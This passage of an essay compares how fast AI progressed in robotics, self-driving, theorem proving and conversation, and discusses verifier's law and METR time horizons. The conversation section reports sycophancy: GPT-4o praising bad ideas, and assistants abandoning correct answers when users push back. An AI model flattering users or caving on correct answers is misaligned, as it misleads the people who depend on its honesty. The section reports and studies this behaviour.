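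According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA are among the far more optimistic technology leaders who expect the methods behind chatbots to produce capable humanoids within a few years. Their best reply to Goldberg is that the rate of data collection has already risen. According to IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*, the data company Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours (over 11 years) of real-world robotics data in a year. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist AI reported 270,000 hours, or 31 years, and said it was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that constant rate, reaching 100,000 years of data would still take nearly 1,700 years. If the total doubled every year, it would take about 12 years.

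Robots may also need much less data. The 100,000-year figure is how much one successful method used to cover a very broad range of subjects, and a robot that clears tables doesn't need most of that. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence described a model, π0.5, that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It was trained on only about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in homes, along with data from other robots and the web. The model still made frequent mistakes, so it is stronger evidence that robots can generalise from modest data than that they can become reliable that way. Goldberg himself expects learning from data to win eventually, and disagrees mainly about when.

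### When failures are rare

The goal of driving is easy to state: reach the destination without hurting anyone. Safety can be tested by counting the people hurt, but this test is weak because serious crashes are rare. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are safe.

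Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. Suppose a driverless car is exactly that dangerous. The chance that it covers n miles without a death is (1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the car is safer than this, a tester needs enough miles that such a run of luck would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

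A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to drive the required distance, even with no deaths. By the same reasoning, a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below the human rate, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

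*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, includes the objection that a test fleet need not be limited to 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But this would put 100,000 cars on the road before anyone knows how often they kill people. If a human sits ready to take over, the miles measure how safe the car and the human are together.

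By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million miles with no human driver, about as many as the best case requires, but it still considers this too few to compare deaths. The comparison has to match the places where its cars drive, and the record is not free of deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a man.

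Less severe crashes are more common, so they provide enough data for a comparison sooner. Over those miles, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than average human drivers would have been in the same areas. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction was 95%, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Waymo did the analysis itself, though it used crash reports that the government publishes, and it left out freeways. A gap that large is hard to attribute to the choice of method.

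These figures are far more useful to the public than to an engineer. They combine years of different software versions, because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to compare. An engineer cannot learn from road deaths whether last week's update helped, and has to rely on proxies such as simulations, near misses and reconstructions of old crashes. Kalra and Paddock noted that the problem grows as the cars improve, because safer cars have fewer failures to count. This slow feedback may partly explain why Tesla's driving software has improved more slowly than AI systems for coding.

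### Robot models and robotaxis in 2025 and 2026

Robotics researchers have recently found ways to avoid some of these testing problems. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at seven institutions used the same type of robot arm but chose their own scenes and tasks instead of copying a scene between laboratories. Each ran two models in turn in the same scene, without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. More than 600 such comparisons produced a ranking of seven models. Like Minsky's imaginary device, this method ranks the models without defining what a good enough robot would be.

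Simulated benchmarks are cheaper, but a high score on one can mean little. Several models had reached about 95% on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks. When *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) slightly changed the camera position or the robot's starting position, success fell below 30% in some cases. The models had apparently learned the test scenes more than the tasks. Longer chores remained difficult even in simulation. In a 2025 contest with 50 household tasks, based on the BEHAVIOR benchmark, the winning entry scored about 26%, including credit for partial success. Figure's 2026 tidying robots look much more capable than that in videos.

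Driverless taxis have meanwhile become an ordinary service in parts of the United States. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo operated in 15 American cities in October. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million rides in California in September, up 50% from a year earlier. The state's regulator recorded 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter, counting even the slightest contact. That was the lowest rate in seven quarters of data.

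The service still depends on people and has not yet shown a profit. Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car about four times per 100 rides in California that quarter, and the cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the same period.

Crash counts also miss some of what people want from a driver. A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury figures. Waymo changed its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses, but reports of this continued. In November, International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported that federal regulators were investigating nearly 2,900 of the cars to see whether the fix had worked. Freeways have also been difficult. Waymo returned to them in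 July after a break of more than two months, then withdrew from them nationwide in November after a ban in California, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026).

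## Theorem proving and open-ended conversation

A computer can check a step in a formal proof in a fraction of a second and get the same result every time, whereas a trial with a robot arm takes minutes and its result depends partly on friction and luck. Researchers have been able to check proofs by computer since the 1950s, yet for some sixty years machines proved very little that mathematicians cared about. By contrast, chatbots went from curiosities to everyday tools within a few years of 2020, even though nobody has agreed on what makes a conversation good.

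### Sixty years with a perfect test

A formal proof is a list of statements in an exact notation. Each statement either is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so checking the list takes no judgement. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for such proofs. It worked backwards from a theorem, using rules of thumb to pick earlier results that might lead to it. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. A few years later, a program by Hao Wang proved all of the book's roughly 200 theorems of this type in about three minutes of computing.

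These theorems were a poor guide to the rest of mathematics. They join whole statements with words like "and", "or" and "not", so a program can settle any of them by trying every combination of true and false. Most mathematics also needs "for every" and "there exists". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary statement of that kind has a proof. A program can find any proof that exists if it searches long enough, but it may run forever if there is none, which McCarthy's definition of a well-defined problem allows.

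In 1965 John Alan Robinson simplified the search with a method called resolution, which replaces many rules of logic with one. The program assumes that the theorem is false and looks for a contradiction. Suppose it has to prove that 12 is even from the facts that 12 is a multiple of four and that every number is either even or not a multiple of four. It assumes that 12 is not even. By the second fact, 12 is then not a multiple of four. This contradicts the first fact, so 12 must be even.

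Resolution always finds a contradiction if the theorem follows from the axioms, but each new statement may combine with all the others. If a program started with ten statements and every pair produced a new one, it would have 55 after one round, 1,495 after two and about 1.1 million after three. Most pairs in a real problem don't combine, but the program still produces far more useless statements than useful ones.

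The best-known success of this approach came in 1996. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins had asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them state that the order and grouping of a sum make no difference. The third is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

where + means "or" and n means "not". Robbins could not settle the question, and neither could the logician Alfred Tarski. William McCune's program EQP, which used a relative of resolution designed for equations, proved that the answer is yes after a search of about eight days. This was 39 years after Simon and Newell had given computers ten years to prove an important new theorem. The problem also suited a machine unusually well, because its axioms fit on three lines. A theorem in modern number theory rests on thousands of definitions and earlier results, and a blind search cannot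 tell which of them matter.

### What a proof checker does

Other researchers used computers to check proofs that people had found. The tool mathematicians now use most for this is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013. In Lean, a proof is a kind of program. To prove "if P and Q, then Q and P", a user writes a function that takes evidence for "P and Q", splits it into evidence for P and evidence for Q, and returns the two in the opposite order. A small part of the software, the kernel, checks that every function receives and returns the right type of evidence. If the user returns the evidence for P twice, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the proof. Because the kernel checks every step, readers don't have to trust the person or machine that wrote the proof.

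The kernel cannot suggest a proof, though. It rejects a proof with one missing step just as it rejects nonsense. Lean displays what remains to prove after each step, but a valid step may not lead to a proof. If a proof takes 20 steps with 50 plausible choices at each, there are 50²⁰, or about 10³⁴, sequences to try.

Writing a proof for a checker was also slow. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to write the whole proof in a form a checker could verify. The checker removed the remaining doubt, but people had supplied the ideas. Since 2017 volunteers have made such work easier by building Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems in Lean.

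### From the olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, combined the proof checker Lean with the learning method behind AlphaZero. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into Lean, producing many versions of each. AlphaProof's network proposed steps, Lean checked them, and each completed proof became training material. The network usually fails at very hard problems and learns little from the attempts. But among millions of problems, some are always just within its reach, so it can keep learning even though the checker gives no partial credit on any single problem.

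At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours in total. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, enough for gold, within the normal time limits. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary prose and human graders marked them, so the year's most famous results in machine proof did not depend on a formal checker.

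Research problems soon followed. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On 6 October, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics, reported a "deluge" of 377 proofs from OpenAI.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero have a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The positions of these points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a partial result that its model Claude had reached while trying to prove the whole hypothesis. According to Scientific American, Claude had tried 650 ideas that failed, using 60 subordinate copies of itself to vet the work.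 The number theorist James Maynard told the magazine that there was "no pathway" from any of these approaches to the full hypothesis.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, having found the proof with Claude. (Maynard may still have been right about the August approaches, since the ideas behind this proof date from October.) Alpöge chose the approach, an analogy with a simpler setting, and Claude did much of the technical work. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams thinks is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

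The Lean community certified the proof in a day, too little time for anyone to have read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) notes that Kevin Buzzard had published them as criteria for AI-written proofs only nine days earlier. First, experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, so Alpöge could not have substituted a more convenient version. Second, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. Third, two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem was Mathlib's statement. Fourth, several checkers written in different programming languages accepted every step. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Only the first check takes much mathematical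 judgement.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis made it harder to suspect that AI companies were choosing famous problems that happened to be easy for machines. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), said that people had for decades named this problem in advance as the one to watch. He added that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

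Two weeks later, in six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³, which is smooth but whose continuous inverse is not smooth at zero, where it has a vertical tangent. To show that a space is a counterexample, a proof has to rule out every possible smooth match. The papers do this with invariants, quantities that must agree whenever two spaces match smoothly. Lean has checked a proof that one counterexample exists, but not the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many. Specialists have only begun to examine the papers.

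The test for a proof was as exact in 1966 as it is in 2026, so it cannot by itself explain the recent burst of progress. The burst came when neural networks, trained with vast amounts of text and computing power, became good at guessing which step to try. Once some guesses succeeded, a checker could verify them for use as training material and catch the errors in the rest. Wei's verifier's law fits this period well but does not account for the long wait before it. Neglect probably explains some of the wait, since automated proof was a small specialty until large companies took it up.

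### Proofs and understanding

Many mathematicians think these achievements miss the purpose of their field. On 11 September 2026, Tao published a declaration by 25 Fields Medallists, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The Chinese business outlet Yicai summarised it in detail in *25 Fields Medallists Jointly Warn* (2026). The signatories accept that AI can solve major open problems but argue that solving a problem is only a tool and a proxy for conceptual understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem usually meant finding a new idea, which others then explained and simplified until students could learn it. The signatories fear that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster will destroy the conditions in which ideas develop. They also complain that some AI solutions were rushed out without proper credit to earlier work.

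The Riemann proof, two months later, was an extreme example of what worried them. Alpöge released only the Lean code, because the prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he announced the result before he had mastered all the mathematics in it. He expects short arguments to follow, and if they do, the lack of understanding may be temporary.

More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagreed with it, replying in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that mathematicians have repeatedly changed their minds about what counts as understanding. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb.

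Others blame mathematics itself for relying on the proxy. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the field was rewarding theorems as if they were its real product long before anyone trained a model. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, reports that mathematicians complain in private about the obsession with who proved what first. Yet when they apply for grants, they give understanding as their goal. A mathematician writing in Boston Review found the word "understand" in the abstracts of nine out of ten grant proposals from one department. If Collas and Bessis are right, AI companies are optimising a measure that mathematicians had already rewarded for decades.

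A checked proof is a proxy for that larger goal, but it directly settles whether a statement is true, and nobody can game it as developers gamed translation metrics. A correct proof may also add to understanding. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted that one of OpenAI's two proofs uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison had defined with two colleagues. That proof has no Lean version yet, and Morrison has invited mathematicians and their AIs to help write one.

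### Predicting the next word

In 1950 Turing proposed a test of conversation in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Few researchers organised their work around it, partly because a program can do well by using tricks. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of the judges at one event by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its odd English and the gaps in its knowledge. When Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the three-way test in 2025 and told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Hardly anyone concluded that conversation was a solved problem. People want answers that are true, useful, tactful and suited to them, and they disagree about how to weigh these qualities.

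Developers made progress by training on two substitutes. The first was to predict the next word. A language model reads some text and gives a probability to each word that might follow. (Real systems use fragments of words, called tokens.) Its loss over N words is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose the text so far is "she put the" and the next three words are "kettle on again", to which the model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.22 and 0.69, so the loss is 3.22 / 3, or about 1.07. If training raises the probability of "kettle" to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.61.

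A model can't reach a very low loss through grammar alone. It needs a fact to predict the word after "the capital of Mongolia is", and some arithmetic to predict the end of a worked sum. The loss also gives partial credit, which a proof checker does not. A small change to the model usually changes the loss slightly, so the training software can calculate which way to adjust each of the model's billions of numbers. Any ordinary text already contains the correct next words, so nobody has to label it.

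In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a language model's prediction error, or loss, fell predictably as the model grew, by about 5% for each doubling in size if data and computing power were not the limit. This gave companies a reason to pay for larger models. OpenAI's GPT-3, released that year with 175 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, could translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for those tasks. But it was poor at conversation. In internet text, one question often follows another, so GPT-3 sometimes answered a question with a list of similar questions.

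### Learning from human preferences

The second substitute was human choice. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. They showed a person pairs of short clips and asked which was better. The robot learned from about 900 such choices, which took the person less than an hour to make.

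Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They first trained the model on good answers that people had written. Next, people ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score r. The reward model predicts that a person will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

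P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that the person chooses A is 73%. If the person chooses B, training raises B's score relative to A's. Chess ratings work similarly. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

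OpenAI trained ChatGPT by a similar method and released it in November 2022. By October 2025 the company reported 800 million weekly users. This is evidence, independent of any benchmark, that ChatGPT is useful, although people also keep using products that flatter them.

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the best-documented weakness of this kind of training. A reward model learns from people's choices between answers, and people sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose in a large set of comparisons. They also found that AI assistants often backed down from correct answers when a user asked "Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.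 Preference training is not the only cause, because Ethan Perez and colleagues had found a similar tendency in 2022 in models trained without it.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o using an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version praised bad ideas so readily that the company withdrew it within days. People could see that it was worse without a full definition of good conversation. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that results from its standard evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. Its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it said afterwards that it would add one.

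### Why conversation moved first

Chatbots were in everyday use well before machines began to settle famous conjectures, even though conversation was far less well defined. So a precise test was not enough for fast progress, and a precise statement of the final goal was not necessary. But conversation did have exact scores, namely the loss and the reward, so definition may still explain part of the difference. A field may need something to measure and improve, but a partial stand-in for the goal can be enough if people notice when it goes wrong. The stand-ins for conversation also rewarded small improvements from the start, whereas proof checkers could guide learning only after researchers had assembled many problems of graded difficulty and built networks that could solve the easier ones.

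Raw difficulty does not put the two fields in a simple order either, because each contains both easy and hard tasks, but it does help explain when progress came. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A workstation like the one used to prove Robbins' conjecture in 1996, at perhaps 100 million operations a second, would have needed about 100 million years to do the same training, so even a precise definition of good conversation could not have produced GPT-3 then.

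The two cases are related, because Claude also began as a next-word predictor. Much of the ability to guess the next step in a proof came from training on ordinary text, after decades of work on exact proof had not produced a good way to do it.

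## Comparing the fields on common yardsticks

Theorem proving has a precise test, but it was not one of the first fields to succeed, so a precise test is probably not the main thing a field needs. The table compares theorem proving with the other five fields, using signs of difficulty that do not depend on how long the work took.

| Field | Goal | Test | How well the score tracks the goal | Signs of difficulty | Pace |
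|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Agreed since the 1950s | Word error rate, shared from the mid-1980s | Well, though it weights all words equally | Noise, distant microphones, overlapping voices | Little visible progress before 1985, then steady; meetings still lag |
| Machine translation | People can compare translations but have no rule for a correct one | Panels of readers, then BLEU from 2002 | Well enough for large differences, worse as systems improve | Needs knowledge of the world | Slow for decades, fast after 2000 |
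| Games | Exact | The result of the game | Perfectly | From 10²⁰ positions to 10¹⁷⁰; hidden cards | Champion-level play from about 1993 (backgammon) to 2016 (Go) |
| Robotics | Exact in contests, vague in homes | Slow physical trials, or simulators | Simulators are accurate for flying, poor for handling objects | Friction and contact; very little data | Fast in desert races, slow to reach streets and homes |
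| Theorem proving | Exact | A proof checker | Perfectly for truth, partly for understanding | No general decision procedure; huge numbers of possible steps | Little for about sixty years, very fast from 2024 |
| Conversation | People disagree | Prediction loss and human choices | Well, until models learn to flatter | About 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 | In everyday use within a few years of 2020 |

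How well a field's problem is defined does not predict how fast the field progresses. Theorem proving stalled for sixty years despite having an exact goal and a reliable test. Conversation has the vaguest goal of the fields, but it moved very quickly once progress began. Difficulty predicts progress better within a field than across fields. It ranks the kinds of speech correctly and the board games roughly correctly, but we have no common unit for comparing the difficulty of a noisy microphone with that of a large game board.

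The six cases better fit a narrower pattern, in which a field that sped up usually had a score that reflected small improvements. Speech had the word error rate, translation had BLEU, game programs had their results against one another, and chatbots had prediction loss. Even the desert race gave partial credit, since a vehicle that covered 20 miles had clearly beaten Sandstorm's 7.4. Theorem proving had no comparable score for a long time. But the same periods also brought faster processors, more data and more money, and six cases are too few to separate these causes.

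### Verifier's law and factoring

Wei's verifier's law is the boldest version of the view that how well a problem is defined determines progress on it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025) starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. Preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics contest and thorough test cases do for a program.

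The law is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei adds that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
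5. It is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

Wei's list combines an agreed goal, a test that is easy to run and a valid proxy with partial credit, which McCarthy found lacking in plain enumeration. Wei admits that most benchmarks fail this fifth condition, because each answer is either right or wrong. He proposes averaging over many examples. A model that solves 3 of 100 coding problems one month and 5 the next has improved measurably, even though each problem was pass-or-fail.

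Averaging, however, is informative only if some attempts succeed. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt has a 37% chance of failing all of its first 1,000 attempts. A blind search for a 20-step proof, with 10³⁴ sequences to try, would in practice never succeed, so its average would stay at zero even if some attempts came closer than others.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, made a similar claim that November. He called verifiability the "most predictive feature" of what neural networks will learn to do well (quoted in Willison, 2025). His test is whether an AI system can practise a task, which means it can start again, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each. Wei's list doesn't include starting again, which matters a good deal in robotics because someone has to put the objects back after each attempt.

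Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also remarks that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular. If so, nearly all the well-known benchmarks were chosen from verifiable tasks, and AI's success on them cannot show that it does worse on less verifiable ones. Testing the law requires hard-to-check tasks on which somebody has still measured progress, or easy-to-check tasks on which progress has been poor.

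Factoring is an easy-to-check task of this kind. Factoring 8,051 means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give it, and anyone can confirm the answer, 83 × 97, on paper. Keles uses factoring in a blog post to rebut the idea that AI can learn anything it can check. A wrong guess gives no information about how wrong it is. Dividing 8,051 by 82, which is one away from a factor, leaves a remainder of 15, while dividing it by 50 leaves a remainder of only 1. A program that favored smaller remainders would therefore move away from the answer.

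The best published factoring methods are far faster than brute-force trials, so Keles overstates the case in writing that nobody has found anything essentially better. Still, in 2020 a team needed the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core to factor a 250-digit number, while a laptop can multiply the two factors back together almost instantly. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor such numbers quickly. That would change the machine and the method but not how the answer is checked.

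Keles considers the reply that a language model could learn to carry out a known factoring procedure step by step, and answers that this is not what people mean when they say a model has got better at a task. A chess network learns patterns in positions that no one wrote into its search procedure, and no similar patterns are known in factoring. Keles proposes "verifiable progress" as the real requirement, meaning that a check must give useful information when it compares two imperfect solutions.

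Factoring does not strictly break Wei's law, because it fails the fifth condition and Wei promises success only for solvable tasks. But whether a task is solvable with the machines and methods of a given year depends on its raw difficulty, so anyone who relies on this qualification concedes much of the argument for raw difficulty. And without a way to tell beforehand which tasks are solvable, a defender of the law can explain any long failure by saying that the task was not solvable yet.

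### Time horizons in different fields

Comparing fields requires a common unit. The evaluation organisation METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it has a 50% success rate. On software and research tasks, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the measure to nine existing benchmarks, including ones for contest mathematics, science questions, computer use and driving.

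The method assumes that a model's chance of success depends on how its horizon, h, compares with the length of the task, t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and it averaged about 0.6 on METR's software tasks. With that value, a model with a one-hour horizon completes 65% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. For multiple-choice questions, the method also accounts for lucky guesses.

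Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, so METR estimated the horizon that would produce that score. If every task takes a person 30 minutes and a model completes 60% of them, its horizon is about 48 minutes. These estimates become unstable near the top of the scale. A score of 95% implies a horizon of 15 hours and a score of 97% implies nearly 28 hours, although every task takes only 30 minutes. METR preferred benchmarks that report easy and hard tasks separately, and regarded individual estimates as noisy.

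For driving, METR used reports of how far Tesla's software drove before the human took over. It defined the software's horizon as the time the car has an even chance of driving without a takeover. If takeovers happen at random once an hour on average, that time is 60 × ln 2, or about 42 minutes.

Horizons in mathematics, science questions and programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Contest mathematics was the fastest, doubling about every three months, which multiplies the horizon by about 16 in a year. Tesla's driving software took about 20 months to double, which is a factor of about 1.5 a year. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

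Horizons for computer use (clicking and typing through ordinary programs and websites) were 40 to 100 times shorter than for mathematics and programming but grew at similar rates. A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that puts computer use just under two years behind, close to METR's estimate.

A field's level therefore doesn't show how fast it is improving. Judged only by its level in early 2025, computer use would have looked stalled. OSWorld, which introduced one of the computer-use tests, found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of sampled failures, often after the model had made a sound plan. An obstacle like that can keep a field's level low for a while without slowing its improvement. Inaccurate clicks may not fully explain the low scores, since models also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying structure.

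Driving lagged in its rate of growth. Both explanations predict this, because driving failures are too rare to give quick feedback and the difficulties are physical. The driving data also cover only Tesla's software. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but could not get the data to include it, and Tesla owners may switch the software on mainly where they trust it.

Human time is also an imperfect sign of difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. This small drop suggests that a video's length has little to do with how hard the questions are. On a set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it.

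Even on software tasks, multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Computer-use horizons in early 2025 were around the bottom of that 2-to-30-minute range. If computer-use tasks have a similar range, some of the rapid growth in their horizons came from tasks that were longer but barely harder.

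Errors in the human times affect growth rates less than they affect horizon lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the software trend under various assumptions. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Even that shift is far too small to close a 40-fold gap between fields. A bias that grows with task length could still distort the rate, for example if METR's better testers took on the harder tasks. As of its January update, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the human times for long tasks are mostly guesses.

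### Checkable work and judgment

The exponential growth in all these fields is little evidence about progress on ill-defined work. As METR points out, benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to run and check, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that the nine benchmarks hardly test. Ease of testing, one part of problem definition, is mostly high across the fields compared, so the remaining differences, from 3 months to 20 and from minutes to hours, must have other causes.

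METR's own software tasks have the same bias. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can evaluate. AI agents did worse on the messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

Evidence of faster progress since 2024 is similarly limited in scope. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three measures: an index that combines many benchmarks, METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. The best fit was a separate straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.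 These models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI warned that the three measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and where companies had concentrated their effort.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although a program scores it too. WeirdML asks models to write code for unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not trained their models for such restricted conditions. If that is right, an automatic score speeds up progress mainly when companies train models on it or on something similar. The evidence is thin because there was only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

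METR has since added tasks that are harder to score, including open-ended ones and others that would take people far longer than those in the original set. By May 2026 its existing tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in November that the capabilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

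Models were still weaker on tasks that require judgment than on coding. They did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They were also asked to design new evaluations of AI, and Newsroom America reported that METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. That verdict passed through two newsrooms and may be blunter than METR's own. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show how fast the models were improving. Estimating a doubling time for judgment would require years of scores on comparable tasks, and each score takes expert time, so it is possible that judgment has been improving as fast as programming from a lower start.

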